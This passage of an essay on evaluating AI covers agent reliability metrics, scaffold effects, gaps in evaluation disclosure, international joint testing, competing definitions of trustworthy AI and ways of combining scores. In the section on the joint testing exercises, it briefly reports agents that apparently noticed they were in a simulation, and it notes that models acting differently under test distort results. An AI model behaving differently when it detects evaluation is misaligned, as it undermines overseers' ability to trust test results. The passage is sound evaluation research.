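An evaluator who knows the reliabilities can reverse the calculation and recover the 0.9. But the formula assumes that the two metrics' errors are unrelated. If one judge model scores both, its biases affect both sets of scores and can raise the correlation. This may help explain why Desai and colleagues found that judge-scored benchmarks ranked models similarly even when the benchmarks tested different concepts.

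### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Inconsistency is a particular concern with AI agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds or changing files. Suppose two agents each have an 80% success rate on 100 tasks. One always completes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, so a company can avoid assigning it those 20. The other succeeds in four of five attempts at every task, and nobody can tell in advance which attempt will fail.

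Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with "outcome consistency". For each task they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and then average over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 because p is always 1 or 0. The second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

The paper groups 12 such metrics under four headings: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong). The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

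Each agent attempted each task five times, with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it. At that setting a model is supposed to choose its most likely output every time, but outcomes still varied. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic and server load can cause such variation. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so their results also vary because they choose outputs partly at random.

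Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task. Models got better at stating how confident they should be. Overall reliability, an average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately over the two years on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

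Five attempts per task is a small number for measuring consistency. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should have a consistency of 0, but with five attempts it would average 0.2, because on some tasks four or five outcomes would match by chance. The study also covers only two benchmarks. Its metrics have already improved because readers found a mistake in how an earlier version calculated outcome consistency.

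Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to describe the agent, whereas a reliability coefficient describes a measurement. With enough attempts, an evaluator can precisely measure the failure rate of an agent that fails one time in five. A single attempt per task can't distinguish the two agents in the example. The same team made this point in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its testing guide. The draft had treated them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

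### Rankings that depend on the scaffold

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark. Hardy and colleagues studied what happens when the scaffold changes, using 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks.

The benchmarks ranked complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, very reliably, with coefficients between 0.94 and 0.99. They ranked the underlying models less reliably, with coefficients between 0.15 and 0.84. An employer buying a finished product can therefore trust a leaderboard more than a developer who uses the same leaderboard to choose a model to build on.

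More tasks would not solve the developer's problem. For a single benchmark, Hardy and colleagues calculate:

reliability = M ÷ (M + T ÷ tasks + S ÷ scaffolds + E ÷ (tasks × scaffolds))

M is how much the models really differ, T is how much their relative performance depends on the task, S is how much it depends on the scaffold, and E is everything else. Suppose M is 1, T is 2, S is 1 and E is 3. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, reliability is 0.48. An unlimited number of tasks raises it only to 0.50, while a second scaffold with the original 50 tasks raises it to 0.64.

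In the real data, an unlimited number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. The estimates of scaffold effects are rough because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

### What evaluators disclose

To reproduce Ana's result, Ben has to know what she did. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited whether published results come with that information. By June 2026 they had collected 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

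They first had to establish what each score referred to. Their schema identifies a score by a path with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and a metric. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, within Artificial Analysis' index. Without the path, a reader might compare this score with one for the whole benchmark.

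The audit covered 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. In 96.5% of them, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The only required settings for ordinary tests are the temperature and the maximum output length. Tests of agents also need details such as the evaluation plan and limits.

Some of that 96.5% of results may still be reproducible, because some tests of reasoning models have no temperature to report and some evaluators may have published settings that didn't reach the database. But even a complete record wouldn't guarantee that a result could be reproduced, since the list leaves out the hardware and the random seed. Comparing developers' records with outsiders' is more informative. Both had published results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained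 none.

Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had information for only 10.7% of the 28 documentation fields they checked. This is a weak measure of how well benchmark developers document their work, because much of the information comes from automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for documentation and the others scored 11%.

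Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so the public record contains no second result to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%).

The 5% is a share of the metric's full scale. Accuracy runs from 0% to 100%, so scores of 70% and 74% count as agreeing, but 70% and 76% do not. The threshold is not adjusted for sampling noise. If Ana and Ben each ran Ana's 200 pairs once with identical set-ups, their scores would differ by more than five points about one time in ten by chance alone. If each wrote their own 200 pairs, this would happen about one time in four. The threshold can also be too loose. On a benchmark where all the leading models score between 94% and 98%, two evaluators could rank them in opposite orders and still count as agreeing.

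Some of the gaps between organisations' scores are far too large to be due to chance. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. One organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

The 51.9% also shouldn't be applied to published results in general. It comes from 181 groups, and evaluators may be more likely to retest a model when they doubt an earlier score. The audit gives a much lower rate, 7.2%, for all of the about 900 model-benchmark pairs reported by more than one party, but many of those pairs presumably had no scores on the same metric to compare.

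### Government institutes run the same tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called NAAIMES, has run joint exercises to find out why results differ. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first, held in October and November 2024. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. SQuAD2.0's F1 score combines precision and recall.

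| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy, first comparison | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K accuracy, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their results were up to 6.5 points apart. They shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that the gap came from differences in how their programs extracted the final answer and how long an answer they allowed. After Singapore updated its result, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

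The SQuAD2.0 gap involved different prompts rather than a mistake of this kind. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time improving its prompt, a kind of adjustment called elicitation, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. A regulator who wants to know what a model could do for a skilled user would want the American figure, while a company whose staff will type simple requests might learn more from the British one. The British and American scores were 9.4 points apart, far more than the teams' reported margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points, which did not include the effect of choosing a different prompt.

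The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). A third, in July 2025, tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) that in one strand, testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They asked the agents to commit fraud in some tasks and checked whether they would leak private information in others. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes elsewhere translated tasks and graded responses. This part of the exercise therefore tested whether graders agree, not whether separate sites get the same behaviour from a model.

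Two judge models often disagreed with the human graders, on 15% to 41% of tasks depending on the judge and the language. About 35% of responses passed overall, so a program that marked every response as a failure would have disagreed with the humans on about 35% of them. By that standard, some of the judges' results were very poor. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but in Mandarin Chinese both judges were stricter.

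The human grades were not a firm standard either, because graders sometimes reached different verdicts on the same record and some tasks had no obvious right answer, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a later joint test that explored these disagreements with more realistic tasks. In the third exercise, at least seven responses in English alone suggested that the agent had noticed the simulation. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, repeating the test does not remove the systematic error this introduces.

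The other strand of the third exercise tested hacking skills. Teams from the UK, the European Union and Australia ran two open models on two benchmarks, starting from a common set-up and changing one thing at a time. Changing the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success. Raising the temperature worsened one model's performance but not the other's, possibly because the second had other settings that limited randomness. Prompts had mattered a good deal on SQuAD2.0, so evaluators can't assume that a choice that made little difference in one test won't matter in another.

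Repetition mattered more. On the easier benchmark, one model had mixed results on 57% of the tasks, solving them in some of its ten attempts and failing them in others. The uncertainty in its success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The formula for Ana's 200 pairs gives the same pattern, since five trials remove 80% of the variance due to inconsistency and the next five remove only another 10%.

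### One evaluator for every model

Having one evaluator test every model removes differences between evaluators. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, in which developers volunteer models and NIST runs them on secret data. Secrecy keeps the test items out of the models' training data. Outside organisations supply the data and a task, and NIST tests every model on the same items, with the same metric and scoring. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard with a measure of uncertainty for each score.

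The programme is small so far. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which give a model text and images:

- controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons (641 trials);
- checking variants in human genomes (10,000 trials);
- recognising public safety emergencies in images (3,000 trials).

Each task has its own metric. At launch, NIST had results from one example model. NIST's *FAQs* caution that performance on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones, though some generalisation may become possible as the collection grows.

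This arrangement lets developers compare their models on equal terms, but Ben can't reproduce the results because he can't have the data. If NIST's software cut off long answers, as Ana's might, the mistake would affect every model's score, and nobody outside would have a second result that could reveal it. The institutes found their GSM8K error because three of them had run the same test and could read one another's logs.

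Evaluators can therefore meet the third premise, but they have to use more items, repeat trials, vary prompts and have a second team repeat the evaluation. Most published results come from a single source and omit some of the settings, so a reader who sees one method beat another by a few points usually can't tell whether it is better.

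## Disagreement over what counts as trustworthy

The argument's fourth premise is that evaluators agree on which properties make a system trustworthy. In its catalogue, the OECD defines a trustworthy system as one that respects the OECD's own AI Principles. Other official bodies have published different definitions, so an employer who consulted several would get different lists of things to test.

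### Four official definitions

The OECD AI Principles are part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which the OECD last revised in 2024. They aren't legally binding, but member countries make a political commitment to them. A group of experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which says AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and turns these criteria into seven requirements.

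In the United States, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) offers voluntary guidance to organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system and treats one, being valid and reliable, as necessary for trustworthiness. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a vocabulary in 2022, ISO/IEC TS 5723, which defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It lists characteristics only as examples.

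| | OECD | European Commission group | NIST | ISO/IEC TS 5723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, safety and security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy or validity | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explainability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
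| Human oversight | Yes | Yes | Not listed | As "controllability" |
| Environmental sustainability | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| What the properties answer to | Rule of law, human rights, democratic values | Law, ethical principles, fundamental rights | Criteria that interested parties value | Stakeholders' expectations |

The first four rows show less agreement than they appear to, because the headings cover different things. The European group counts accuracy as part of "technical robustness and safety". NIST defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, and warns that it can conflict with accuracy. If a vendor makes its screener more accurate on ordinary résumés but less accurate on oddly formatted ones, a European evaluator could record a gain under robustness while an American one records a loss.

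The last row matters most when the people affected by a system want different things. Suppose an employer in a country without a law against age discrimination buys a screener that rejects everyone over 50, and the vendor can prove that it does so every time. The screener verifiably meets the employer's expectations. The rejected applicants are stakeholders too, but the ISO/IEC definition includes no rule for ranking their expectations against the employer's. The OECD's definition settles this case because its second principle includes non-discrimination and equality, whatever the buyer wants. However, only the ISO/IEC definition makes verification part of trustworthiness, and evaluators have reason to like that because it excludes systems whose good behaviour nobody can check.

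### Shared names and different meanings

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena analysed 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

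The study's other main finding was that the documents diverged on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice, although people often cite it as evidence of a global consensus. Under "justice and fairness", some documents called for the prevention of bias, some for a right to challenge decisions, and others for fair access to the benefits of AI. An employer could prevent bias without doing anything about the other two. Documents that called for responsibility seldom defined it, and they named different people as responsible.

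Later reviews have the same problem. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reviews of AI principles, including the one by Jobin and colleagues. The number of shared principles they found ranged from three to ten. Fairness or justice appeared on nine of the ten lists. Accountability appeared on seven under that name, on nine if "responsibility" means the same thing, and on all ten if it also counts as part of "explicability", a term that one set of reviewers coined to cover both intelligibility and accountability. Whether the reviewers agree therefore depends on which terms are treated as synonyms.

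The shared names still give evaluators a checklist of topics to consider, although they don't specify what to measure for each one. A company that had never thought about privacy, for example, would learn from the list that it should.

### Whether a machine can deserve trust

Some philosophers object to the phrase "trustworthy AI" altogether, drawing on Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. To rely on something is to count on it to behave in a certain way. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock, which Baier describes as reliance rather than trust. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. To trust people, in Baier's account, is to depend on their goodwill and accept that they could turn out not to have any, so trust can be betrayed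 in a way that mere reliance cannot.

Mark Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people can rely on AI, as an employer might rely on a résumé screener, but cannot trust it. He considers three accounts of trust. The first requires the trusted party to be moved by something like goodwill, and the second requires that people can hold it responsible for its actions. He says AI can meet neither condition. The third requires only a rational prediction of how the other party will behave. AI can meet that condition, but Ryan thinks this account describes reliance and shouldn't be called trust. In his view, only the people and organisations behind a system can be trustworthy.

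Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the European expert group, was harsher. In a newspaper article published the same day as the guidelines, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy, and described it as a marketing story that industry had invented.

If this view is right, Onora O'Neill's work suggests that evaluators should look for evidence of competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. She has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures that people need this evidence about others, and that more trust is a poor goal because trusting people who don't deserve it is a mistake. Ana can test the screener's competence and reliability by running résumés through it. To judge the vendor's honesty, she would need to know whether it published the tests that went badly and whether it will warn customers before it switches to a cheaper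 model. A metric that uses only the screener's outputs can't show either.

Defenders of "trustworthy AI" have looked for a sense of "trust" that applies to machines. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen notes that climbers talk of trusting their ropes, and argues that to trust something is to stop questioning whether it will do its job. A recruiter who no longer looks at the résumés an AI screener rejects trusts the screener in this sense. This account makes sense of trust in machines, but the recruiter's trust doesn't show that the screener deserves it.

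Two other proposals come closer to a standard that evaluators could apply, because they make claims of trustworthiness testable. Alon Jacovi and colleagues, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), call a system trustworthy with respect to a stated commitment, or contract, if it is capable of keeping that commitment. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), treat trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and derive a machine's obligations from its function. For example, Ana and Ben could check the commitment "This screener rejects equal shares of qualified men and women" by the end of the week.

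But someone has to choose the commitment or specify the function. The vendor may say the screener's function is to fill vacancies quickly, while the union may say it is to consider every applicant properly. The disagreement about trustworthiness then becomes a disagreement about which contract to test.

The dispute over the word affects an evaluator's work less than the intensity of the debate suggests. Whichever side is right, someone should test the system and someone should look into the company that supplies it. The official lists already mix the two, since they include accountability, which concerns the people answerable for a system and which NIST says relates partly to the system's external setting. The danger is that a vendor will test its software, earn the label "trustworthy", and let buyers assume that someone has also checked the vendor.

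### Whether the disagreement can end

If evaluators disagree about what counts as trustworthy only because nobody has defined the term carefully, a good committee could settle the matter by defining it. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that no definition can settle some disagreements. For example, people dispute what counts as art or democracy for generations, with good arguments on several sides.

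Gallie illustrated this with an invented sport. The title of champions goes to whichever team plays the game best, and no fixed count of wins decides it. One team's supporters admire its speed, and another's admire its control. Each group calls its own team the true champions and can give real reasons. A statistician with a complete record of the matches couldn't settle the dispute, because the supporters disagree about what good play is.

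Gallie gave seven conditions for such a concept, and trustworthiness meets the first five fairly well:

- The word expresses approval.
- What it praises has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank those parts differently. NIST accepts this when it says that some characteristics will matter more than others in a given situation.
- The concept can change with circumstances. In 2024 the OECD added explicit references to misinformation and environmental sustainability.
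- People who use the word know that others use it differently and argue against them.

The other two conditions are that everyone traces the concept back to an example they all accept as authoritative, and that continued argument plausibly helps people live up to that example. Gallie included them to distinguish contested concepts from ones that people have merely confused. Trustworthiness meets these conditions less well, because no AI system serves as the agreed model of a trustworthy one. An engineer may have an airliner in mind, a trade unionist a fair-minded manager, and a philosopher a loyal friend.

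Some of the disagreement may be confusion, because people use "trustworthy" to mean several different things. If so, cataloguers could drop the word and ask separately whether a system is accurate, whether it is lawful and whether its vendor is honest.

The remedy would not work for every property on the list. Social justice was one of Gallie's own examples, and Jacobs and Wallach, who brought construct validity into the debate about algorithms, apply his term to fairness. Ana and Ben can give their two metrics separate names and still disagree about what an employer owes applicants. By contrast, evaluators may argue about how to test resistance to hidden instructions in a résumé, but hardly anyone disputes what it means. Comparing methods should therefore bring agreement on some properties much sooner than on others.

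### Agreement without shared reasons

People can sometimes agree on a test even if they will never agree about fairness. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained that people often support the same decision for different reasons, without stating those reasons. For example, two people can vote for the same law to protect an endangered species, one because they believe humans have duties to nature and the other because the species may yield a medicine. Sunstein thought that judges do this constantly, and that it lets people with deep disagreements live and work together.

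Evaluators could likewise agree on what to report without agreeing on what fairness is. For example, an employer, a union and a lawyer might all accept that an audit should report the shares of qualified men and qualified women that the screener rejects. The employer may want to stop losing good candidates, the union may think that equally qualified people deserve equal chances, and the lawyer may worry about being sued.

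Sunstein also described the reverse: people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. Constitutions often work this way, and so do the official definitions of trustworthy AI. The OECD's members agreed on the word "fairness", but users of a catalogue also have to agree on what to calculate. Agreement on the principle may depend on leaving open how to test for it.

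Metzinger, for example, recounts working on a list of "red lines" for the European group, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons. Other members objected to the phrase and to the word "non-negotiable", and the final text presented some of these uses as examples of "critical concerns". More people could sign the document because this wording committed them to less. Despite the criticism, Metzinger still considered it the best document of its kind in the world.

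Useful agreements like this last only while the parties' different reasons support the same choice. Suppose the screener rejects 30 of 100 qualified men and 50 of 100 qualified women, and the vendor offers an update that closes the gap by rejecting 50 of each. The agreed metric would then show no difference between the sexes. But the employer would lose 20 more good candidates, and the union would have to decide whether equal chances are worth having when they come from making men's chances worse. The three parties would then have to discuss their reasons, which they had so far avoided.

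### Political conflict over the NIST framework

The American framework shows how agreement on general terms can break down. In its online introduction to the *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST calls the document a "consensus resource" and describes 18 months of open work with more than 240 organisations. This is the kind of process the standards bodies mean by consensus. In July 2025, two and a half years after publication, the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove the framework's references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

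None of these three topics is one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The closest is fairness, which NIST says includes "concerns for equality and equity". The revision could therefore remove only a few words, or it could remove fairness from the list. Press accounts differ on the revision's scope. FedScoop's *Trump AI action plan details race with China* quotes the instruction as written, while IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role* describes the goal more broadly, as removing references to bias and discrimination.

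Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, defended the plan before a House panel in January 2026. He wanted NIST to focus on "advanced scientific metrology", the science of measurement, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). IAPP also reports the argument that political rhetoric "devalues and corrupts" the agency's work.

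This argument has some merit, because a measurement agency can report how often a screener rejects qualified women without ruling on what rate is too high. People of all parties could use that number. But someone first has to decide whether rejections by sex are worth counting, and either choice is a judgement. The NIST framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

The administration still addresses bias. FedScoop reports that a companion order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", defines "unbiased AI" and directs officials to write guidance on assessing models against that definition. The order covers ideological slant in a model's answers, whereas metrics such as the impact ratio concern how a system treats groups of people, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

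In August 2026, more than a year after the instruction to revise the framework, NIST was still displaying the 2023 text with a notice that a new version was in progress. NIST has kept using the word "trustworthy" since the change of government. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a version of the framework on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The term "AI" may not last as long. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, a September order told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead, although legal definitions stay the same for now.

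The United States also remains a member of the OECD, whose principles name misinformation, diversity and environmental sustainability. A US company that follows both its government's planned framework and the OECD principles its government has endorsed would have conflicting guidance on these topics.

Civil rights groups pressed NIST from the other direction. On 31 March 2026, 18 organisations responded to the agency's draft guide to automated benchmark tests in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The signatories included the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy and Technology and UnidosUS. They praised the effort to make evaluations valid and reproducible, and had few objections to the testing procedure itself.

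The Alliance tried out the draft guide by testing whether several language models steered home buyers of different races towards different neighbourhoods. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when the evaluator defines what to measure and why. Its complaint was about this step, because an evaluator can follow the rest of the guide faultlessly without ever looking for discrimination.

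The groups therefore asked NIST to have evaluators test AI in high-stakes fields for disparate impact and for disparate treatment, meaning different outputs for people who differ only in a protected trait such as race. They wanted evaluators to document whether their chosen benchmarks can detect such disparities. They also asked for monitoring after release, new benchmarks in fields such as housing, lending and employment, and human checks alongside automated scores. In the raw data, the Alliance's staff had found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

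The National Fair Housing Alliance gives no figures from its housing test, so the letter is better evidence of what the groups want than of how often models steer buyers. The letter also asks for things the guide can't do, such as make assessment "mandatory". NIST is writing the guide for voluntary adoption, so a company could ignore the new text just as it could ignore the old.

Kratsios and the civil rights groups could probably agree on how to run a benchmark, how many times to repeat it and how to report the uncertainty. They disagree about whether the evaluation should cover unequal treatment, and better statistics won't resolve that disagreement.

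### Combining several properties into one verdict

Evaluators who agree on a list of properties and a metric for each still face another choice if they want to say which system is more trustworthy overall. Suppose they score two résumé screeners from 0 to 100 on three properties.

| | Fairness | Robustness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| System Q | 70 | 75 | 70 |

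The obvious method is a weighted total. With equal weights, Q wins by 71.7 to 70. If fairness counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, P wins:

P: 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 60 = 75

Q: 0.5 × 70 + 0.25 × 75 + 0.25 × 70 = 71.25

If robustness and transparency split the remaining weight equally, the top-ranked screener changes when the weight on fairness crosses about 38%. Testing the screeners can't determine whether the right weight is above or below that.

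The ranking that equal weights produce depends on how the evaluator built each scale, so equal weighting is not a neutral choice. Suppose no system can score below 50 on this fairness metric, a fault of the kind that Rampisela and colleagues found in metrics for recommender systems. Rescaling the scores to use the full range from 0 to 100 turns P's 90 into 80 and Q's 70 into 40. With equal weights, P now wins by 66.7 to 61.7, although neither screener has changed.

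The choice of official definition can also reverse the result. Suppose P scores 70 for environmental sustainability and Q, which uses far more electricity, scores 40. With equal weights, an evaluator working from NIST's characteristics would leave out sustainability and prefer Q. An evaluator working from the European requirements would include it and prefer P, by 70 to 63.75.

Papademas and colleagues try to make the overall score less subjective by using PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. They represent the requirements for trustworthy AI as points in a network, where the score of each depends on the scores of those connected to it. The network replaces the list of weights, but somebody still has to decide which requirements to connect, and two experts who would have chosen different weights may well connect them differently.

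### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem as proof that no fair way of combining such scores exists. The theorem is about rules for turning the rankings of a group's members into a single group ranking. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule can produce a consistent group ranking from every possible set of individual rankings and also meet three conditions. If every member prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two. No member may be a dictator, whose preference always decides.

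The theorem can be applied to screeners by treating each property as a voter. With only P and Q, the theorem doesn't apply, and a majority vote works. Q beats P by two votes to one because it wins on robustness and transparency. Now suppose there is a third system, R, which scores 80 on fairness, 50 on robustness and 80 on transparency. P beats R on fairness and robustness, and R beats Q on fairness and transparency. But Q beats P, so the majority ranking is circular and there is no best system.

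Weighted totals can't produce a cyclic ranking. With equal weights, Q scores 71.7, while P and R score 70 each. Totals escape Arrow's theorem because they use the size of the gaps between systems as well as their order, which is more information than Arrow allowed. But they assume that a point of fairness can be traded against a point of robustness at a known rate. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring each voter's preferences on a separate numerical scale is not enough to avoid the impossibility if the scales can't be compared. Adding up scores is therefore consistent with the theorem, but evaluators can't get an overall ranking from only the order of systems on each property while keeping all of Arrow's conditions.

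Arrow's ban on dictators is also less compelling for properties than for people. A voter who always gets their way wrongs the other voters, but a property such as robustness can't be wronged. A hospital might decide to always choose the safer of two systems and use other properties only to break ties, and many patients would approve. That rule is consistent with Arrow's theorem.

### Thresholds and separate scores

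Another approach is to require a minimum on every property, so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. The European guidelines do this. As The IT Law Wiki quotes them, being lawful, ethical and robust are each "necessary but not sufficient", so a very robust system that breaks the law is not trustworthy. NIST similarly calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

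If each score must be at least 65, Q passes and P fails, but the result reverses if the only minimum is 80 for fairness. A minimum is clearly appropriate where a law forbids something outright, because an employer can't offset illegal discrimination with excellent documentation. Elsewhere, cut-offs need as much justification as weights do. They also discard information. With a minimum of 65 for each score, a system that scores 66 on everything passes, while one that scores 99, 99 and 64 fails.

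Measurement error can make a screener fail a strict minimum that it actually meets. Suppose a screener's true accuracy is 66% on each of three tests, and the evaluator uses 200 items per test. By chance, it would score below the 65% minimum on any given test more than a third of the time. If the errors are independent, it would fail at least one of the three tests about three-quarters of the time. Each property a committee adds to the list makes an undeserved failure more likely, unless evaluators also use more items or allow a margin for error.

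Evaluators can also report the three scores separately and let readers decide. A union that cares most about fairness would choose P, and an employer who receives résumés in many formats might choose Q, but both can accept the same report. They will also agree on the choice when one system scores higher than its rivals on every property, because that system wins under any positive weights. NIST similarly holds that analysis can show that trade-offs exist and how large they are, but that resolving them depends on the values at stake and organisations should do so openly.

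Separate scores are more work for the reader. A small business comparing ten screeners on seven properties gets 70 numbers, and may well look for someone to summarize them. Businesses that publish rankings or sell trust marks do this, and they should publish their weights and cut-offs along with the scores so that buyers with other priorities can recalculate the results.

The argument for catalogues can hold without its fourth premise if evaluators accept a separate score for each property, because they then need to agree only on how to test each one.

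## Fields in which comparing measures produced agreement

The argument's fifth premise is that evaluators adopt what does best in comparisons, and that what they adopt is good. Other fields have compared their measures for decades, so their history can show when the first half holds. Researchers in machine translation, document search and health care all reached some agreement this way, but on different things and at very different speeds.

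### BLEU and the yearly test of translation metrics

BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, scores a translation by how many of its word sequences also occur in a human translator's version, called the reference. Suppose the reference is "the patient should take two tablets after breakfast" and a program writes "the patient should take ten tablets after breakfast". Seven of the program's eight words match. So do five of its seven two-word sequences, three of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these shares and takes the fourth root:

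BLEU = (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.50

A translation shorter than its reference also loses points, since otherwise a program could score well by translating only the easy parts.

Another program outputs "the patient needs two pills once breakfast is over". This is correct, but the basic version of BLEU gives it 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. A patient who followed the translation that scored 0.50 would take five times the dose. IBM's researchers designed BLEU for whole test sets, where such scoring errors partly cancel out. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) explain in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements than Corpus-level* that the usual software adds up the matches in all the sentences before dividing, which gives long sentences more weight than short ones.

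The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared metrics every year since 2008. Its organisers take many systems' translations of the same texts, collect human ratings of them, and score the same translations with every metric. The metrics that agree best with the human ratings, which WMT (2026) calls the "gold standard", rank highest. Researchers can also submit challenge sets, which are translations designed to make metrics fail.

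A metric can agree with people about which system is better overall, or about which translation of a particular passage is better. For systems, WMT has recently used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confident the human ratings and the metric are that one system beats another:

score for a pair of systems = 1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

If the human ratings and the metric favour the same system, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.30 respectively, the metric scores 0.72 for that pair. It ranked the two systems correctly, but with much weaker statistical evidence than the human ratings gave. The metric's final score is the average over all pairs.

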